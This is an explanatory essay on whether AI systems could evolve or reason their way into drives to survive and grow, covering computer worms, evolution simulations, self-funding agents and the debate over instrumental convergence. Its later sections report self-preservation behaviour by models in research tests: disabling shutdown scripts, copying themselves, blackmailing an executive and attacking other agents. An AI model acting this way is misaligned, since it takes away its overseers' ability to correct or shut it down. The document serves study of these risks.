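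More demand does not always make electricity more expensive. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared American states and found that prices had tended to rise less where demand grew more between 2019 and 2024. When a grid has spare capacity, new customers can hold prices down by helping to pay its large fixed costs. PJM's prices jumped because demand was growing faster than companies could build power stations.

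Memory chip prices rose even faster. AI processors use a kind of memory that takes up about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for the memory used in phones and laptops. Reuters reported that Samsung raised the price of one common server memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. In December, the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply larger customers. The research firm TrendForce then predicted that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in the first quarter of 2026.

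Companies bought all of this, not AI systems acting for themselves, because people pay for AI services or because investors expect that they will. Many of the people who pay more for a laptop also use a chatbot, and may gain more than they lose. The price rises are therefore poor evidence about what AI systems want, but better evidence for Moravec's mechanism, since buyers with no interest in laptops made them more expensive by competing for the same factories.

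High prices also encourage companies to build more factories and power stations, which may bring prices down again after a few years. This is why people can usually cope with a sudden rise in demand. Building would help much less if the demand were for farmland, because nobody can make much more of it, or if an AI's demand kept growing faster than people could build.

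## Self-copying programs, AI agents and selection for growth

Data centres have multiplied because people pay for what runs in them. A few computer programs have instead spread by copying themselves, without anyone wanting them. They are the closest thing in computing to a population that only persists and grows.

### Programs that did little but spread

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet, which had about 60,000 computers. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the program infected up to 6,000 machines within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres.

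The program carried no instructions to destroy anything, but it kept installing itself on machines that already had it until they ran out of memory and processor time. An MIT network manager told The Harvard Crimson (1988) that Morris had got a number in the program wrong by a factor of a thousand, so it spread far faster than he intended. University experts cleared it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. Cleaning up still cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*.

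This was exploitation competition. The copies also starved one another, and a copy on a crashed machine could not spread any further.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), an early analysis sent to network operators, estimated that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected at least 75,000 machines. At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer took about ten minutes to reach most of the machines it could infect, because after three minutes its copies were sending so much traffic that many networks ran out of bandwidth, which acted as something like a carrying capacity.

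CAIDA (2003), an internet research group, reported that the Slammer worm had no malicious payload but did considerable harm by overloading networks and knocking out database servers. Some cash machines stopped working. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm spread too fast for people to respond effectively.

These two programs are good evidence that copying alone can do harm, but much weaker evidence of how much harm an AI would do. Neither program could earn money, repair a machine or change its own code, and restarting a computer removed Slammer, at least until the computer was reinfected. An AI that could plan would be harder to remove. It would also have good reason not to crash the machines it was running on, so it might do its damage more slowly and less visibly.

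### Parasites in Tierra

Neither worm evolved, but in 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs could evolve. He wrote the first program himself, which *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes as the usual way to start such experiments. The program had 80 instructions and did nothing except copy itself. Every program got a share of processor time, and random errors sometimes changed the copies. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted old and faulty programs.

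Programs with only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead, so they could not reproduce alone, but they took less time to copy. These parasites left the neighbour's code intact and harmed it only by filling memory that the neighbour's offspring could have used. Some of the longer programs then evolved resistance. Later programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry compares these developments with biological evolution and says that such digital worlds also produce deception and arms races.

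Parasites evolved in Tierra without Ray writing one, because selection favoured whatever left the most copies and living off a neighbour was a good way to do that. A line of AI copies that started out using only spare computers could change in the same way if its copies varied and nobody corrected them. But Ray had built random errors into Tierra on purpose. A real AI could compare each copy with the original and delete any that differed, which would leave very little variation for selection to act on.

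### Language models that need energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents in a simulated world where they had to find energy to survive. They based it on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. At every step, each agent received a description of its surroundings and chose what to do next. Staying still used one unit of energy, moving used two and reproducing used 150. An agent that found a source of energy gained 50 units, and one that ran out of energy died. Agents could also give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take theirs. The instructions included these rules but no goal.

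Masumori and Ikegami tested agents with plentiful energy using one small model, GPT-4o-mini, with sharing and attacks turned off. The population grew exponentially for all 200 steps, and most agents reproduced almost as soon as they had enough energy. A longer test allowed sharing and attacks but capped the population at 60. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were once they had plenty of energy and their population had reached the cap, but GPT-4o agents went on exploring.

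For the scarcity test, the researchers put two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy and no way to find more. They tested eight models, then repeated the test after telling the agent, in one extra sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the share of trials in which each model attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared |
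|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The "shared" column is for the standard instructions. One agent sent its victim an apology: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

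All these percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told about the game. Even if the extra sentence made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't support this well. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the larger models tested, and neither ever attacked.

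### A drive or an imitation?

Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They think the models picked these up from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. A model could still act on a habit it learned by imitation, so it would be more useful to know whether it behaves the same way when the story around it changes.

The experiment told agents that they could "die" and "kill", listed their parents and descendants, and asked them to describe their thoughts and feelings. A model that was only continuing a story about starvation might well write an attack. Replacing "kill" with milder words made little difference in preliminary tests, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking when it was told about the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often. Boudry makes a similar point about deception in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that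 a language model can produce what looks like a selfish plan, just as it can produce a declaration of love, without having any interests for the plan to serve.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a lethal patch of poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed every time when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, so those three are very unlikely to have had a strong drive to persist, at least in this setting. The agents that refused may not have had one either, because they needed to stay alive to fetch the treasure.

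An AI that attacks people because it is imitating a desperate character is still dangerous, but changing its instructions might stop it. An AI with a final goal of persisting would keep that goal regardless of what it was told about the situation.

Later studies have changed the design rather than repeated it. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) deducted energy from five small models for every word fragment they generated. The smaller models lost 30 units per thousand fragments and the largest lost 45, while correct answers to exam questions added between 200 and 800. The researchers told every agent to stay active. They also told agents in some groups to maximise their own energy and agents in the others to maximise the group's total.

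Agents rarely sabotaged one another, even in a version that made sabotage easy. When the goal was the group's total, some agents shut themselves down by giving away energy to revive others. When each agent was working for itself, some gave the others self-serving advice. The instructions therefore seem to have mattered more than any general wish to survive. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) also describes agents that needed energy but had no economic instructions, and these traded, negotiated and temporarily supported one another. So scarcity does not reliably turn language models against each other, and the violence in the Sugarscape study may be due as much to the particular models and wording as to anything general about AI.

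### Agents that pay for themselves

Some developers have built AI agents that must earn money to keep running. Sigil Wen's Automaton, released in February 2026, gives a language model a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it rent computers, change its own code and pay its own bills, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). The cryptocurrency publication Bankless says the agent is designed to survive rather than to complete tasks, and that it spends less when its balance is low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. Automaton's makers advertise that it can also copy itself.

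This is closer to the imaginary AI than anything a large AI company sells. But the drive to persist is in the software around the model. Developers trained the model itself for other purposes, and it can also help someone with their homework.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what such agents would need to keep going without people. An agent has to earn at least as much as it spends:

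E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is its total costs, including computing, software and failed attempts. They cite an AI agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a cheap model that could run for about a dollar an hour. An agent with both that income and that cost would make a profit of $32 a week. It could not necessarily double its profit by making a copy, though, because the copy's posts would compete for the same readers.

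To survive as a line of copies, the agents would also have to start new copies faster than people shut old ones down. If each copy started an average of 0.3 new ones a week and people shut down 20% of all copies each week, the population would grow by about 10% a week and more than a hundredfold in a year. The population would die out if people shut down 40% each week instead.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that any agent could support itself for long. The project Build or die (2026) records agents that ran out of money. One went through 950 cycles in May without attracting a single customer. Another handled five requests, all of them free. The record leaves out agents that were still running, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it does show that designing an agent to survive doesn't ensure that it will. Agents built on more capable models might earn much more,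 but they would also face more competition from other people using the same models, which would push prices down.

### The argument from natural selection

If some self-funding agents succeeded and people copied the successful ones, AI systems might come to have a persistence drive without anyone deciding to give them one. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin considered enough for natural selection:

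1. Individuals differ. AI systems have different designs, training and behaviour.
2. Later individuals inherit features from earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and methods, and often build a new model from an old one.
3. Some variants spread more than others. People run millions of copies of some systems and abandon the rest.

These conditions don't require DNA, or even a wish to reproduce. Suppose 1% of AI systems have a trait that makes people copy them 10% more than the rest in each generation. After 49 generations, more than half of all systems would have the trait.

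Hendrycks then argued that the traits that spread would tend to be selfish. Companies and governments want to beat their rivals, so they would choose the most effective agents and hand them more and more decisions. He expected effective agents to be deceptive, to seek power and to have weak moral constraints. Animals evolve to help one another mostly when they are related or can expect something in return, and he thought advanced AI would have neither reason to help people.

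*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls any trait "selfish" if it expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, even if it was only doing what they asked. Selection could therefore make AI more selfish in this sense without producing any system that wants to persist or grow. Wheat has no desires, yet it now covers more than two million square kilometres because people find it useful.

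### Dogs and wolves

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI could meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI with domesticated animals. Wolves that hunt well and defend themselves leave more offspring. Dogs leave more offspring if people like them, and a dog that attacks people may be put down before it can breed. Natural selection in Lewontin's sense applies to both, but it favours putting oneself first only in wolves.

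On this view, the important question is who controls reproduction. People decided what to keep, change and release between GPT-4 and GPT-5; the models did not compete to leave offspring. People also generally want AI to be helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich do not think human selection makes AI safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could select AI weapons for how well they kill.

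In the example with 10% more copying, the dispute depends on how many of the systems with the selfish trait developers find and discard. The trait would become rarer if they removed more than about 9% of those systems in every generation, and would keep spreading if they removed fewer. Domestication therefore works only as long as breeders can recognise the trait and are willing to give up the benefits that come with it.

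Boudry and Friederich point to aircraft and nuclear power as evidence that competition need not make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and regulators and courts punish airlines that neglect safety. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers bear much of the risk of a crash themselves, whereas someone who uses an AI that slowly takes electricity or land from everybody else may have little reason to stop using it.

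Boudry and Friederich admit that AI systems are also harder to inspect than aeroplanes, but reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. They object that it would already have to be selfish to want to, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection must create selfishness. It is less reassuring if selfishness first appears by accident, because selection would then only have to preserve it.

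### If AI escapes its breeders

Boudry and Friederich think that AI could become dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced without human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, think this may happen soon. Their 2026 article *Evolvable AI* distinguishes between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which whatever spreads best becomes common.

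They argue that farm animals are a misleading comparison. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, which does not make the animals harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Anyone can also copy and alter a model once its developer has published it, so a company might select for obedience while its users select for something else. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes too, and this produced many kinds of dog, not one selfish kind. He adds that chess programs have become far better at chess than any person without becoming harder to switch off, but these programs act only on a chessboard, so they have had no way to resist being switched off.

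In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing. A million copies, each doing one task a day, would together fail about ten times a day. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or copied themselves to other machines without permission. They accept that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but think the behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

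Once selection for growth began, attempts to stop it could make it worse. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect that imperfect controls would likewise favour AI systems that could get around them. Boudry agrees, and thinks it plausible that self-copying AI will eventually get loose, by accident or on purpose, but he expects a long arms race rather than the end of humanity. He points out that computer viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s without coming close to destroying civilisation, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

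The record of computer viruses is reassuring about today's software, but most viruses could not redesign themselves or earn money. The comparison with parasites depends on the parasite needing its host. Squirrelpox can wipe out the red squirrels in a wood because the virus survives in grey squirrels. An AI that could maintain itself without people would be more like squirrelpox than a parasite with only one host.

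Despite these disagreements, Boudry and his critics support much the same ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. Regulators would still have to decide which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose testing whether the whole system around a model could evolve, not just what the model can do.

### Is self-perpetuation the only real goal?

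Freestone goes further than Hendrycks and holds that self-perpetuation is the only real goal, because things that don't perpetuate themselves disappear and any other goal lasts only if it helps its holder persist. On this view, an AI that cared only about paperclips would eventually lose out to one that cared about lasting.

This is a reasonable account of which things last, but a poor account of what they want. Natural selection shaped people for hundreds of thousands of years, yet they use contraception, adopt other people's children and sometimes die for a cause. They want food, sex and company, which usually helped their ancestors leave descendants, and they still want these things when they don't lead to descendants. Selection on AI might similarly produce a mix of goals that happened to help it spread. An AI might be able to satisfy some of these goals completely, which would make them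 much less dangerous than a pure drive to grow.

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry make a more specific argument, which doesn't depend on the AI's initial goal. They imagine machinery that makes and replaces all its own parts. The parts vary, and so do their effects on the surroundings. Variations that make a part more likely to last or get replaced become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Over time, the machinery would shift its surroundings towards what machines need, such as dry air and plenty of power, and away from what people need. Ellen and Landry believe that no control system could detect and correct all these effects, so even an AI built to protect people would drift.

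The mechanism is plausible, and Tierra shows a small version of it. The claim that nobody could ever stop it is much harder to support. Computers can copy files almost perfectly, and a factory can measure its products against a fixed design and scrap those that differ. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that a superintelligent AI would accept blind evolution when it could plan its own. Ellen and Landry would reply that a factory cannot check every effect its products have on the outside world. But some drift would be harmless if it were slow enough for people, or an AI working for them, to notice and reverse. Neither side has measured how fast it would be.

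### Which traits training favours

Developers also select among behaviours inside a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. *Physics of RL*, which presents a simple mathematical model of this process, suggests that more varied training favours reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what the scoring system rewards and does that, which works on many different tasks.

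Training on varied tasks can favor a general strategy over tricks that each solve only one task. Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.1, and the general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than each trick. If all 100 rounds use the same task, the general strategy and that task's trick grow equally, so the general strategy remains a thousand times rarer. If the model instead spends ten rounds on each of ten tasks, each trick gets only ten boosts while the general strategy gets 100, and the general strategy ends up about five times as common as any one trick.

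In the *Physics of RL* model too, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. But the starting point still matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits that are already common gain most. Developers may therefore have more influence over a model's character before this kind of training than after it.

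Seeking a high score is different from wanting to persist or grow. A model's task usually ends whether or not it does well, and training does not reward it for still existing next year. Varied training might reward a model for avoiding an early shutdown, or for getting more computing power when a task allows it, because these help with many tasks. These would be useful habits but not necessarily final goals. Training would favour a persistence drive much more directly if developers scored agents on how long they stayed in business, or a growth drive if they scored them on how many money-making copies they had. This is mathematically possible, and an investor in self-funding agents might consider both measures sensible.

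### Why restraint tends to lose

Even if most AI systems limited their growth for people's sake, the ones that did not could take over. In the model of a single shared resource, for example, people broke even when 2 units of the resource were free, and the AI broke even at 1. If a considerate AI builds new machines only while more than 2 units are free, people can live alongside it indefinitely.

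Next, a second AI arrives with identical hardware but no such rule. It keeps growing until only 1 unit is free. The considerate AI stops building, and its machines wear out at 5% a year, so half of them are gone in about 14 years. The human population shrinks by 1% a year and halves in about 70 years. By keeping its rule, the considerate AI eventually disappears and gains people only a little time. If it had dropped the rule, it would have survived, but people would have been no better off.

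A ruthless AI has an advantage over a considerate one because it can take whatever the considerate one leaves for people. Fishing captains face the same problem. A captain who leaves enough fish in the sea to breed has a smaller catch, and other boats may take those fish anyway.

Copies of a growing AI might also compete with each other. Most cells in a human body obey signals to stop dividing, but a cancer cell ignores them and outgrows its neighbours. The cancer usually dies with the patient, but that doesn't prevent new cancers from arising. Similarly, if one copy of an AI ignored a limit on the number of copies, its descendants could become the most common kind unless the other copies checked for them.

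Enforcement can change the result. In the example, suppose a court confiscates 5% of the ruthless AI's machines every year. The AI now loses 10% a year instead of 5%, so its break-even level rises from 1 unit to 2, the same as people's. If the court takes more than 5%, people can outlast the ruthless AI, and the considerate AI can keep its rule without being driven out. Similarly, honeybee workers can lay their own eggs, but other workers eat most of them, so a worker gains little by laying.

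Restraint sometimes survives without enforcement, when it benefits whatever shows it. In the 1950s, Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but somewhat milder strains soon became more common because infected rabbits lived longer and had more time to pass them on. Boudry mentions this general tendency as a reason for optimism. But the milder strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected, because selection favoured mildness only as far as it helped the virus spread.

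For people, it also matters whom the rules protect. Several powerful AI systems might agree not to seize one another's machines, because each could retaliate, and might enforce that agreement effectively. They would have no such reason to protect a wheat field whose owner could not retaliate. People would need to be able to punish violations themselves, or have allies that benefited from doing it for them. They would also need to act early, because once an AI has doubled in size, the court in the example has to confiscate twice as many machines from it each year.

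## Instrumental convergence and its critics

AI systems might come to want survival and resources through selection or, more directly, through instrumental convergence. If instrumental convergence is real, the worries about an AI that only wants to persist and grow would also apply to many systems built for other purposes.

### A chess robot that resists being switched off

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued against the idea that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. His main example was a robot that wants only to play good chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he predicted that without very careful design it would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The argument runs roughly as follows:

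1. The robot has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. How engineers built it does not matter.
2. It can change its own software. An improvement pays off for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. It gets rid of inconsistent preferences, because they waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. An agent without such flaws behaves as if it were maximising the average value of some score, which economists call its utility function.
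4. It protects its utility function, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess.
5. It protects itself, because a robot that is switched off plays no chess.
6. It gathers space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and nothing in the goal makes it care who loses them.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the fifth step to a single sentence and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it. A system can also protect itself by making copies. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it would want to spread those copies out, but would still usually want to preserve itself because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

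Omohundro called these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he listed exceptions to the fourth step. For example, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, because enemies who could see that desire would be afraid to attack. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a friendlier case, in which an agent makes itself want to honour every contract so that others will trust it.

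Bostrom added that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI would not necessarily see calculating pi forever as pointless. He also argued that many intelligent agents would be likely to try to survive, keep their goals, improve their thinking and technology, and gain resources, because these would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. An AI that wanted digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, then turn on them once it expected to get more digits without them.

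### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model before criticising it. An agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. It values a reward one step later at γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

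Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts perfectly, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E means the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward in every state is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5. A robot that can enter any one of three rooms and stay there will pick the one with the highest reward, which averages 0.75. If it has to choose between those rooms and being switched off, there is a 25% chance that being switched off has the highest of the four rewards, and only then will it choose that.

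Turner and colleagues proved two general results of this kind. First, a state tends to have at least as much power as another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's once the states are relabelled. Second, moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice, provided the agent cannot reach either set some other way. "Tends to" means that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

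These theorems assume an agent that acts perfectly in a small, fully specified world. Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that Turner and Tadepalli extended the results in 2022 to many other ways of making decisions. Krakovna and Kramár extended them in 2023 to goals an agent might pick up in training. But the theorems are about keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would also take resources at the expense of others.

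Thorstad objects that the results depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through but never leave. If Dreamland had 100 states in the example above, the best state would be in Dreamland about 97% of the time. Nobody believes we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, so counting states is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

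This is a good objection to the theorems but not to Omohundro's original argument. The chess robot would have as much reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being switched off, because it could not play chess in either case.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling rewards. He would rate helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but his actual ratings are not just luck, because he learned his values. An AI learns its values too, through training, so the share of shuffles that favour a behaviour is not the chance that training will produce it.

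### What an AI with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. He therefore asks what we should expect a perfectly rational AI, which he calls Sia, to choose if we knew nothing about her desires. He models this ignorance by giving each way the world could turn out its own random score.

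Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one saves her life and the other ends it. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more than two options or makes several choices in a row.

The first is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain result and two others each have two equally likely results. If the scores follow a bell curve, Sia picks the certain option about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. This is because an average of two random scores is less likely to be very high than a single score.

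Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between two prizes, but changing her desires now would make her certain to choose the first. Keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves only one possible outcome. When the scores of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

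The third bias is towards having more choices later. If someone offers Sia a different prize on each of five days and she can take only one, she will let the first go 80% of the time.

None of these is a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines a version of Russian roulette in which staying safe ends the game, while surviving a round brings another choice. A Sia with random desires would be more likely to play than to stay safe, because playing leads to more choices.

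Clark replies that an AI's own goal gives it a reason to survive, whatever most other goals would require. If the goal takes a year of work, being switched off after a month makes success less likely. This is correct for goals of that kind, and developers do want AI that can finish long jobs. Gallow's Sia also has strange preferences. Each possible world gets its own random score, so she might strongly prefer a world with 1,000 paperclips to one with 1,001.

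But Clark accepts that the argument shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it does not predict what an AI will do. Some ordinary goals create almost no incentive to gather resources. If Sia wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, building a power station first would only delay the delivery.

### When more power is clearly better

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis that its critics have missed. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including how likely it can make them. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and may accept some risk to get it.

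On this definition, survival usually beats death, because a living agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, and usually has other options too. Gallow's roulette player is an exception because staying safe takes away all her later choices. In real life, staying safe rarely does this. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power also fit the definition, though less neatly.

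Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely at about 11% each. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% rather than 11%.

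The ranking becomes clear again near absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want that, unless its other prospects were already excellent or the attempt would require large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot get close to absolute power. The imaginary AI is about as capable as a large company, so it would also start far from absolute power, but it might later get close.

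Tarsney does not find this especially comforting. He thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### How much would be enough?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts that agents have a reason to do whatever promotes their goals, but argues that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. For example, eating people would serve almost any goal a man called Brett might have better than eating poison would. This is no reason to fear Brett, because he can eat other food.

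An enormous amount of resources would serve almost any goal better than none, but an AI would rarely have to choose between the two. The alarming claim is that an enormous amount is better than a moderate one, which is false for many goals. If you want a stick of gum, a dollar is as good as a million. Sharadin points out that people could even give every AI a basic income, so that none had to choose between taking everything and having nothing.

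The main reply is that more resources could always make an AI slightly more likely to achieve a modest goal, as with the AI that only wanted a charged battery. Sharadin thinks that such reasons to acquire resources, if they exist, are probably very weak, but a weak reason is enough for an AI that has no stronger reason to do something else.

Thorstad similarly separates three claims: that power is useful, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to leave humanity permanently powerless. Money is useful to him and he works for a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. He argues that to show AI would be catastrophic, we would have to show that it cares far too little about what happens to people.

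He grants that training can go wrong, as when one simple program learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. But he expects systems that have learned from most of human writing to make such mistakes less often. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when carrying out a task.

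### Do AI systems have goals in this sense?

Other critics reject the first step of Omohundro's argument. Boudry argues that the word "goal" makes it easy to project onto software what people know about living things, which evolved to keep themselves alive. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has a meaning only within the set of moves its designers gave it to search. Stopping someone from pulling the plug is not a chess move, so the program will never evaluate it, however much computing power it has.

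This is right about ordinary chess programs, but today's AI agents can edit files, run code and send emails, so their options can include interfering with their own shutdown. Clark's definition of a goal also avoids much of Boudry's worry. Under this definition, a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it maximises some score, whether or not it feels anything. Researchers would have to test how well that assumption predicts the behaviour of any particular AI.

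Heylighen objects that instrumental convergence assumes a single overriding goal, which living things do not have. People who want to lose weight eat freely when they are hungry, and remember that goal when they are less hungry. An AI with several competing goals might likewise avoid taking any of them to extremes. But having many goals does not prevent conflict over resources, since animals with many needs still fight over food.

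In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the fourth step. They argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. A reader who discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong called this a debate over words. In the reader's view, it matters whether an AI cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would presumably refuse a drug that made him enjoy killing, whether or not taking it would be irrational.

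### Shutdown tests on real models

Researchers can now test some of these claims directly. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by three organisations. In one, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered with the program in 7 of 100.

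Apollo Research gave another OpenAI model, o1, a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests. Anthropic put 16 models to work in a simulated company's email system. In one test, each model discovered that an executive was planning to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair.

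The researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and in the blackmail test they removed the less harmful options. The results do not show that any model wanted to survive for its own sake. Palisade's shutdown would have stopped o3 from finishing its maths problems, so o3 may have resisted it for the same reason as the chess robot. Training might also have taught o3 to get round obstacles to a correct answer.

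This explanation fits less well with Palisade's finding that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which should make no difference to the problem they were working on. They might have been imitating stories about doomed machines, as might the models in the energy experiments.

Training can change this behaviour a great deal. According to Chin, training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced Claude's blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. xAI's Grok 4 still interfered with its shutdown about 90% of the time after Palisade strengthened the instruction to allow it. These differences support Gallow and Thorstad's view that an AI's behaviour depends on the goals it learned in training. They are also consistent with Omohundro's view that the drives appear unless someone works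 against them.

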